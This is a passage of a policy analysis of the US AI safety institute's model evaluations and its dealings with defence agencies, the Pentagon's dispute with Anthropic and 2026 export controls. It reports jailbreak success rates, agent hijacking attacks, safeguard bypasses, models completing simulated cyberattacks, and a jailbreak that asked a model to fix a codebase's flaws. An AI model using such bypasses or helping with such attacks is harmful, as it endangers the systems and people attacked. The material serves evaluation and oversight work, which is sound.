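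One objection is that CAISI based its headline finding on a comparison of V3.1, an open-weight model, with GPT-5 and Opus 4, commercial models available only through their developers. CAISI also compared V3.1 with gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models that a company could run on its own computers. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the table, losing only on cyberattack. The strongest American models are the right comparison for judging a race between countries, but gpt-oss is more relevant to a buyer who needs open weights.

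The jailbreak figures raise a similar problem if CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers with no added filters, as it later ran GLM-5.2. The 94% would then describe the model without filters, and a hosted service built on the same model might refuse more. But many users of open models do run them without filters. The result hardly matters for a determined criminal, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether, as NIST acknowledges in the GLM-5.2 report. This applies to American open models too.

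CAISI chose a small, cheap American model for the cost comparison, which makes sense if it performs as well as DeepSeek's. In the same kind of comparison seven months later, China's DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. NIST published this among its key findings, which is decent evidence that its testers were not simply looking for results that suited American companies.

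The slant test is harder to defend as a general measure of bias because it measures only how often models repeat the Chinese government's claims. American models' low scores therefore show only that they seldom repeat those claims. The test suits CAISI's mandate to look for malign foreign influence, but a buyer in Brazil or India might also want to know about American influence.

The most serious objection is that the commerce secretary used the measurement to promote American exports. In NIST's announcement, Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The scores support the first claim for cyberattack, but in general knowledge the best American model led by only about one percentage point. They don't support the second claim about foreign AI as a whole, because CAISI had tested one company in one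 country. The weak resistance of DeepSeek's agents to hijacking is still a good reason to be careful with them.

These concerns make the numbers less persuasive abroad, particularly where outsiders can't rerun a private benchmark, but they don't prove the numbers wrong. CAISI has since partly addressed them. For V4 Pro, it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. NIST's announcement of that evaluation doesn't quote the secretary.

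### How far Chinese models are behind

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, though CAISI found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, well above V3.1, but the two tied on Cybench at 40%. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its question set, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones for DeepSeek. NIST did not express the model's lag in months.

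CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months before. DeepSeek's own results put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. The choice of benchmarks explains most of this difference. V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 or ahead of it on public science and mathematics tests. But it scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, and 46% to 63% on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning.

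V4 Pro might have memorised public questions in training, but it also fell well short of Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that NIST describes as public. Memorisation is therefore probably not the whole explanation, and V4 Pro does seem weaker at long practical tasks than at exam questions. Eight months is the better estimate for someone who wants a model to do long practical tasks.

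GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, narrowed the gap in June 2026. CAISI rated it about equal to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cyberattack, which implies a lag of about six months overall and four in cyberattack. The British institute similarly estimated a lag of four to seven months for the cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. All these figures compare release dates, not when a laboratory first had a capability, so they would miss any lead that American developers hold in unreleased models.

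GLM-5.2 also did fairly well on security. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, and it withstood more attempts by an automated attacker than the other open-weight models, though fewer than the closed American ones. Lutnick's warning about foreign AI therefore applies less to this model than it did to DeepSeek's a year earlier.

The British and American institutes tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, together in July 2026, before its weights were public. It scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In *The Last Ones*, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This is the most worrying part of the result, because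 an attacker who can try ten times needs only one attempt to work.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI's assessment of 17 September found it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, according to Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic reports that in its own simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains from the comparison. Anthropic also found that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks by itself, which broadly agrees with CAISI's results, but the percentages come from Anthropic alone.

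### Requests that don't look malicious

To test GLM-5.2's safeguards for its report on the model, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which ask for a working attack without mentioning a victim or a crime. The model seems to have reacted to how a request was worded rather than to what the request would produce.

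However, refusing an unclear request is not always right, because people who defend software also build attacks to show that a flaw is real. Blocking every such request would block these defenders too, so CAISI's safeguards benchmark used only requests with an obviously malicious purpose. It therefore does not measure how models respond to malicious users who don't state their purpose.

Scale AI designed the DualChem benchmark for unclear chemistry requests of this kind. It was the first product of the company's February 2025 agreement with the institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) confirms that this was a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The government chose the subject. Experts wrote or selected 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed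 them. Scale AI keeps the questions private.

Scale AI published the benchmark on 28 October 2026, after running about 30 frontier models on it. The models typically answered half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Their ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

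Sehwag also described the project as a study of how much uplift a novice could get. The scores Scale AI reported can't show this, because they are for models alone, with no group of novices for comparison. The models' errors matter here because a chemist might notice them, but a novice probably wouldn't. If a procedure had five steps and a model got each right independently 67% of the time, it would get all five right in about 13% of cases (0.67^5). The finding about refusals is more immediately useful, because a developer can act on it without knowing the size of the uplift.

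### The evaluations that nobody outside has seen

In May 2026, NIST said the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then it had published five, which covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, the three DeepSeek models of 2025 (in a single report), Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Some of the five published evaluations may not count toward the 40. NIST gave that total while describing its agreements with developers, and no such agreement covers the Chinese models. If the total includes only work under the agreements, the institute had published just two of those evaluations, the joint tests from 2024. NIST also hasn't explained whether a model that CAISI tests for both biology and cyberattack counts once or twice. In either case, the public had seen at most about an eighth of the total.

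The published evaluations also don't represent the unpublished ones well. They mainly measure how far China is behind, and readers can't infer from them how often CAISI finds a serious danger in an American model before release, or what the developer does about it.

Some of the strongest public evidence about American models comes from the reports on Chinese ones, which include them for comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected defenders, scored 57% on ExploitBench, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. The Kimi K3 report shows that four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack in *The Last Ones*, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. CAISI tested the American models in both reports with system-level safeguards switched off, so the scores show what the models could do for the developer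 or for someone who got past those safeguards.

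## Work with defence and intelligence agencies

Defence, intelligence and energy agencies hold much of the classified knowledge that a tester needs to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon or break into a military network. The U.S. institute therefore has to work with them. A civilian tester can have four kinds of relationship with such agencies.

An AI safety institute can convene defence and intelligence agencies, bringing their experts together and setting the agenda while each agency keeps control of its own staff and secrets. It can supply them with measurements by running tests that they are free to use or ignore. It can also take tasks from them, in which case they choose what it tests. It answers to them if they can also direct its staff, cut its budget or stop it from publishing.

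The institute's relationship with a defence agency matters most when a result is unwelcome. Suppose the institute found that a model the Air Force had just bought was easy to hijack. If it only convened or supplied the Air Force, it could share the result with the Air Force and publish it, as long as the commerce secretary agreed. If it took tasks from the Air Force, the Air Force might never have assigned the test. If it answered to the Air Force, it would need the Air Force's permission to publish.

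In practice the institute answers to the commerce secretary, who renamed it and rewrote its duties in 2025. Presidents Biden and Trump each issued a memorandum on AI and national security. Neither memorandum put the institute under a defence or intelligence agency, but the two gave it very different roles in working with those agencies.

### Biden's memorandum of October 2024

In October 2024 the White House issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, NSM-25, which divided the testing of frontier models between civilian and security agencies. In it, Biden made the institute the government's "primary" point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing before and after release. Howard Lutnick described CAISI's role in almost the same words in June 2025, so this part of its mandate predates the first renaming, although it was not among the institute's goals of May 2024.

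The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", which includes models that carry out malicious acts on their own. Its tests were also to cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate.

Other agencies were responsible for the classified work. The NSA had 120 days to develop rapid tests of how much a misused model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department had the same time to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, its nuclear weapons agency. The department was to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model. It would test the model largely as received and, where appropriate, a version its testers had modified to bring out more of its abilities.

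Biden also required any agency that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute was to tell the developer. At least once a year, the institute had to report to the president, through the national security adviser, on its findings and on whether any fixes had worked. Biden did not require the institute to publish the report.

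The institute also had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. In late 2024, it and the British institute jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

Biden limited the institute's responsibilities so that they did not include evaluating AI systems that the government might itself use for national security. Any agency that wanted to use such a system had to evaluate it. For example, the institute could test whether a terrorist could misuse a chatbot, but if the military wanted to use the same chatbot, it had to arrange separate tests.

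### What Trump put in its place

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, sixteen months into his second term. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mostly about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. The public text does not mention the institute, NIST or the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary is not among its 15 addressees.

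| Subject | October 2024 | June 2026, public text |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI developers | The institute is the primary contact for voluntary testing | The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and the director of national intelligence form their own partnerships to protect AI technology |
| Test methods | The institute for unclassified tests, the NSA and the Energy Department for classified ones | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence |
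| Nuclear and radiological tests | The Energy Department | No specific instruction |
| Other agencies' test results | Go to the institute within 30 days | No such rule |
| Annual report on tests of frontier models | From the institute to the president | No such rule |

Under the new memorandum, the NSA's centre for AI security can offer companies joint red-team exercises, threat intelligence and help vetting staff. Trump asked agencies to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable", so a developer can now build a close relationship with the NSA without going through CAISI. The director of national intelligence is to prioritise the study of foreign AI, which overlaps with CAISI's duty to assess it. Three days earlier, in Executive Order 14409, Trump had also assigned the NSA's director to decide which models count as covered frontier models.

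The institute's absence is only weak evidence that its role has shrunk. Trump promised a classified annex within 90 days, which may give the institute work that outsiders can't see. The new test methods, due by early October, seem meant mainly for AI that security agencies use themselves, a field Biden had already kept the institute out of. The duties that Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025 also remained in force, including coordinating with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

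The loss of the 30-day rule is harder to dismiss, because no public rule obliges other agencies to share their results with the institute. They may still do so, but if they don't, the institute could miss a serious finding about a model it has also tested.

### The TRAINS Taskforce and classified testing

The TRAINS Taskforce is the institute's clearest example of bringing agencies together. The institute chairs it, and according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, each member contributes its expertise, equipment and resources. The founding members included the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office from the Pentagon, ten national laboratories from the Energy Department, and CISA from Homeland Security. One of the laboratories, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, announced its membership in December 2024 (PNNL, 2024).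 By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

NIST presented TRAINS in November 2024 as a way of carrying out Biden's memorandum, but the taskforce survived the change of president and grew under CAISI. Its members were to work together on new evaluation methods and benchmarks, risk assessments and red-teaming. NIST has since said that evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests of company models and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. NIST did not credit TRAINS with a specific benchmark, assessment or report in either announcement. This may be because the subject is secret or because the taskforce does little more than meet.

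The institute chairs the meetings but can't order the NSA to reveal an attack technique. It probably gets cooperation because it can offer early access to unreleased models in return, under its agreements with the developers. If the security agencies get the same access through their own partnerships, they will have less reason to attend.

Classified testing also depends on this exchange. Lutnick asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, while the May 2026 company agreements support testing in classified environments. The two are compatible if CAISI arranges access to the model and agencies with the relevant expertise run the classified part of the test.

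Testing is difficult in practice because neither the government nor the developers want to hand over their secrets, which is also the problem behind CAISI's project with OpenMined. Even a list of questions about a weapon can reveal which steps the government considers hard. For nuclear risks, Biden asked the Energy Department to work out the technical and legal means of moving private models quickly and securely into its own facilities, where testers could also use restricted nuclear data. NIST has not said how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations included a classified part.

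### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI some work of its own and some that it shares with the defence agencies. The best-known task is evaluating Chinese frontier models, which led to the DeepSeek report two months later. CAISI was also to publish guidelines to help federal agencies carry out their own evaluations. Defence agencies may use the information CAISI supplies through both tasks.

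The plan also called for CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions to build evaluations together, which closely resembles what TRAINS was already supposed to do. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* notes that most of the plan's safety measures are guidance, standards and voluntary evaluations, with no binding rules.

CAISI comes closer to taking tasks from a defence agency in a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. MeriTalk reports that CAISI and the National Science Foundation are to work with DARPA on understanding how models reach their answers, controlling models, and making them more resistant to attack. The plan's reason, quoted by Breaking Defense, is that even experts often cannot tell why a model produced a specific output, which makes advanced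 AI hard to use where lives are at stake. As the programme's leader, DARPA will presumably choose many of the research questions, but it would not control CAISI's budget or other work, so the institute would still not answer to it.

The Pentagon was also to coordinate "AI hackathons" with the departments of Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security. At these events, outside experts attack government AI systems without damaging them and report the faults they find.

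All of these were recommended actions, which is only weak evidence that anyone carried them out. The evidence is stronger for the evaluations of Chinese models, because NIST has published several.

### The defence authorization acts

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the Pentagon and often for other agencies. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025 with nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Neither *The NDAA* nor the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes any provision that gives the institute a task. NIST has some influence, because a new security framework for the Pentagon's AI contractors must draw on its existing guidance on computer security.

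The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to set up a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include procedures for using assessments by any other executive agency to meet its requirements, but the Pentagon does not have to accept those assessments. For example, if CAISI had already tested how well a model resists hijacking, the Pentagon might be able to accept the result instead of repeating the test.

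The timetable is slow. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, while developers release new frontier models many times a year. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that a major system must have at least 500 users a year, so a very powerful model that a few officers use for highly consequential work might not have to be assessed.

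Congress also banned DeepSeek's products, and AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally, from the Pentagon's systems. Waivers are possible for purposes such as research and evaluation. CAISI had published its critical report on DeepSeek less than three months earlier, but the ban depends on a system's country of origin, not its test results. The act treats Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the same way, even though it resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's older models. CAISI's findings about Chinese models are therefore more useful to companies and foreign governments, which can still choose to use those models.

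U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* directs the intelligence community's own chief AI officer to set testing standards for publicly available models that run in classified environments. The Congressional Research Service lists safety, fairness and transparency among the things those standards must cover, so Congress kept some of the older vocabulary of AI safety. The act also provides for a National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* That institute is a Pentagon body, unrelated to the similarly named one at Commerce.

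The drafts for fiscal year 2027 also concentrate on how the Pentagon uses AI. A House Armed Services subcommittee text includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for rapid model deployment. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the Senate's committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in June 2026 that stress human judgment while urging the department to "maximize uses" of such technologies. The bill to put the institute into law went separately through the House science committee, which approved it later that month, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsors treated the institute as a matter for the committee that oversees NIST, not as part of the defence establishment.

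### How the Pentagon tests AI for its own use

Like the U.S. institute, the Pentagon's main AI office has had three names, but it has also moved up and down its department's hierarchy. It began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under the chief information officer, and later became the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Supporters argued that the move would bring research closer to deployment.

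On 13 November 2026 the Department of War renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, under Trump's order on terminology. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the department promised that existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". The change resembled CAISI's renaming as CAISSI in this respect.

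But the Pentagon office also became harder to hold to account. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website named only two officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the armed forces use for command, battlefield awareness and intelligence. Congress and outside experts now have more trouble finding out who is responsible, though an officer who finds a fault in Maven may know whom to call.

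The head of the Super Intelligence Office also leads the team that will write the new assessment framework. The office therefore has to spread AI through the armed forces quickly and decide how to judge whether a model is good enough. This conflict is sharper than the one in CAISI's mandate because the office is judging tools that it wants its own department to adopt.

In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put speed of adoption ahead of testing (Department of War, 2026). He set a goal of having the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the possible blockers to remove, and created a monthly board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect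 alignment". This may be right for software that summarises documents, but it is much more doubtful for systems that help choose targets, which the memo also covers.

The memo also gave the AI office 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", another primary criterion for purchases. Hegseth wanted to exclude models with "ideological 'tuning'" that stops them from answering truthfully, but he didn't explain how to identify such tuning. A benchmark needs an answer key, which is easy to write for a factual question such as the range of a missile. On a disputed political question, however, whoever writes the key decides what counts as objective. CAISI faced a milder form of this problem when it measured how often models repeat the Chinese government's claims, because it had a defined set of claims to look for.

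Hegseth also required every contract for AI services to include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. AI companies normally publish usage policies that forbid certain uses of their models, some of which may be legal. With this clause, the law would set the only limits on how the armed forces could use a model.

The Pentagon has also tried to improve its tests. In March 2026 it and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, software that connects to different models, runs tests on them and reports the results. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*, the project, called Mystic Depot, requires benchmark developers to identify the abilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, and build realistic scenarios for unclassified, secret and top secret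 work. The harness should also show whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

Mystic Depot has no stated role for CAISI, although the institute uses software of the same kind. If the project succeeds, the government will have two sets of tests for the same commercial models, one of them mostly secret. Some duplication is reasonable because they test for different things.

### Testing a tool and testing for danger

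The institute looks for misuse and military testers look for usefulness, so they can judge the same result in opposite ways. The institute sees a high score on cyberattack tasks as a danger, but a military hacking unit might see a useful tool. A refusal to discuss explosives means that a model's safeguards are working, but an army engineer who needs to clear a minefield would call it a fault.

The two kinds of testing also need different statistics. Suppose a model completes a cyberattack in 10% of independent attempts. The model is dangerous in public hands, because a criminal who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). An officer who can try only once would find the same model nearly useless, since the chance of success is 10%.

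One success is enough to prove that a dangerous outcome is possible, but proving reliability takes many trials. A tool that works only 95% of the time would still pass 59 trials in a row about 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05), so a tester needs 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the tool works at least 95% of the time. This is expensive if each trial is a field exercise, and the tester has to start again whenever the developer updates the model. A rule that soldiers should have every new model within 30 days leaves little time for this testing.

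Military tests also have to cover the conditions in which a system will be used. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends measuring, for example, whether a system identifies objects in satellite images correctly, follows the rules of engagement, responds fast enough and withstands manipulated data. It also recommends testing the people who use the system. In a DARPA programme on air combat, test pilots often overrode an AI agent too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that testing the agent alone would have missed.

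When the institute tests models for danger, the main question about people is how much a model helps an attacker, often a novice. Its results also go to different people than the Pentagon's. The institute depends on the developer to fix any weakness it finds, whereas the Pentagon can refuse to buy the product, limit its use or train its staff differently.

Some measurements serve both civilian and military purposes. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email endangers both a company and a military headquarters, so the Pentagon could sensibly reuse CAISI's hijacking results under its new framework. However, those results would not show that the agent writes good logistics plans. Biden's rule that agencies should themselves evaluate the AI they use was therefore sound, even though it left the Pentagon to judge its own purchases.

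### The exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic has worked with the institute since August 2024. In 2026, while the institute was testing the company's models, the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic as a supplier by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise the government's systems.

Basumallik and colleagues write that Anthropic and the Pentagon split over contract terms in February 2026. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause, from the month before, did not allow such exceptions.

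Courts have since ruled differently on two designations made under separate laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

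The government's argument has some force. A commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that a developer who disapproves can't switch it off or change it. Trump's June memorandum made this general policy. Under it, no company may be able to disable or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

However, the argument applies to any developer that runs a closed model on its own computers, because it can change or withdraw the model whatever its views on weapons. Anthropic stood out because it had openly asked for limits on how the government used its models. This makes the California court's concern about retaliation easier to understand, although a buyer might reasonably worry more about a supplier that has announced its objections. A contract that forbade changes without notice, or a copy of the model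 on the government's own computers, would address the technical risk for every supplier.

The institute could in principle help to measure that risk, for example by checking whether a developer could alter a model after the Pentagon had installed it. None of its published evaluations does this. They measure skills, safeguards, resistance to hijacking and political slant, and good results on all four would not have rebutted the government's argument. The designation was a decision about whom to buy from, and Biden's memorandum, still in force when the dispute began, left such decisions to the purchasing agency.

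The institute continued to work with Anthropic. In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios that the partnership was ongoing, and CAISI's later report on GLM-5.2 included results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview without its system-level safeguards, a version CAISI could hardly have obtained without the company's help. The two departments' positions are compatible, since a government may want to know what a model can do even if it won't buy it. But CAISI's role as industry's "primary point of contact" gave it no say over how the Pentagon treated one of its oldest partners, and a developer that gives one part of the government access to its unreleased models can't count on better treatment from another.

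Trump's June memorandum could lead to more cases like this. It requires the heads of defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) identifies this "pattern of conduct" rule as one of the main points for contractors. Civil-liberties advocates object on other grounds. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

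The rule probably doesn't apply to the institute's agreements, under which the company volunteers its models and Commerce buys nothing. Agencies that the rule does cover may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". The Pentagon could therefore end a company's contracts but keep testing its models, as long as it reported the exception to the White House within 30 days.

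## Voluntary review and licensing: the 2026 order and the export controls on Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the armed forces would buy. In June 2026, another part of the government forced the company to withdraw two models from all its customers, ten days after President Trump had signed an order making pre-release review voluntary. This led people to argue about whether American developers now need permission to release a frontier model.

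### What happens to a developer that says no

The simplest way to tell a voluntary review from a licence is by what happens to a developer that refuses. A developer that refuses a voluntary review can still release its model, though it loses the benefits of taking part, such as free testing by experts. If a licence is required, releasing the model without one breaks the law, and the government can punish the developer or stop the release.

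A "de facto" licence exists when no law requires permission but the government uses some other power against those who don't ask for it. Suppose a city has no permits for street musicians, but the police fine musicians for blocking the pavement if they play without the mayor's approval. A sensible musician will ask the mayor first. One fine is weak evidence of a de facto licence, because the musician may really have been blocking the pavement. The evidence is stronger if the fines follow refusals, or if other musicians start asking.

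### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that hospitals and banks could use such a model to repair their systems, while criminals could use it to shut those systems down. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May some officials wanted the government to get new models first, but without the power to block their release.

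Later that month Trump nearly issued an order with a 90-day review. He withdrew it over concerns that the delay would make American companies less competitive with China, as Ferren and Nguyen explain in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Council on Foreign Relations). The Brennan Center cites media reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, played a key role in the withdrawal and dropped his opposition once the review was shortened to 30 days.

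Little else changed. One critic, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, called the shorter review a very small concession and thought the order still prepared the way for licensing. But the shorter review matters commercially. The British institute estimated that the best closed models lead open ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. If so, a 90-day delay would use up roughly half of that lead or more, and a 30-day delay at most a quarter.

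### What Section 3 of the order sets up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the review (Federal Register, 2026).

They had to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models meet it and are therefore covered frontier models. Before deciding, the director consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. The threshold concerns only cyber skills, so a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

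The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, on agreed confidentiality and security terms, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. Early access is meant to let defenders, such as operators of critical infrastructure, find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

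The 30 days come before release to these trusted partners, not before release to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that many press accounts missed this. The order sets no deadline for public release, so if the developer and the government agreed, the partners could have the model to themselves for a year, or permanently.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3, so the government could still stop a release under other powers. Section 5 preserves the legal authority that agencies already had, including the Commerce Department's control of exports.

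Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence this way because the order cites no statute that would support one, and that the courts would quickly have stopped it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. It also warns that developers that take part may face probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that the government's store of sensitive details could attract attackers.

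### Where the order leaves Commerce and the institute

The order gives the Commerce Department a minor role. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the benchmarks and the framework. The order does not list the department among those the NSA's director consults about a particular model, and it does not mention CAISI.

CAISI had been testing models before release since 2024. In May 2026 the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, recommended that CAISI run a review in which developers would share models with new capabilities a few weeks before release. The review would need no new law. Trump later adopted a similar review and timetable but gave the work to other agencies.

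Formally, the U.S. institute went from being the main pre-release tester to being part of an agency that others consult. But it kept its company agreements and its testers, and the government relied on them within weeks. Its publishing may have been restricted more than its testing. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites a report that the administration told CAISI, days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments. NIST published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so any such instruction was either narrower than reported or short-lived.

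The department as a whole had lost less influence than the institute, because it still controlled exports.

### The export controls of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and was signed by Howard Lutnick, who also oversees the institute.

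Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

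Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But CyberScoop also found that the private reports behind the decision described capabilities that older models, some of them Chinese, already had.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an administration official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This reason is broader than the jailbreak alone, and a better argument. If federal networks were not ready for attackers with Mythos's skills, a delay would have helped to protect them even if the jailbreak was trivial. But the same argument would apply to any company's model of similar ability.

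No formal test under the order took place before the directive, because the classified benchmarks were not due until 1 August. Anthropic says that before the launch the U.S. government, the British institute and private groups had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden capabilities. Transformer attributes the government's decision to a separate jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, and could find no agreed threshold behind the decision.

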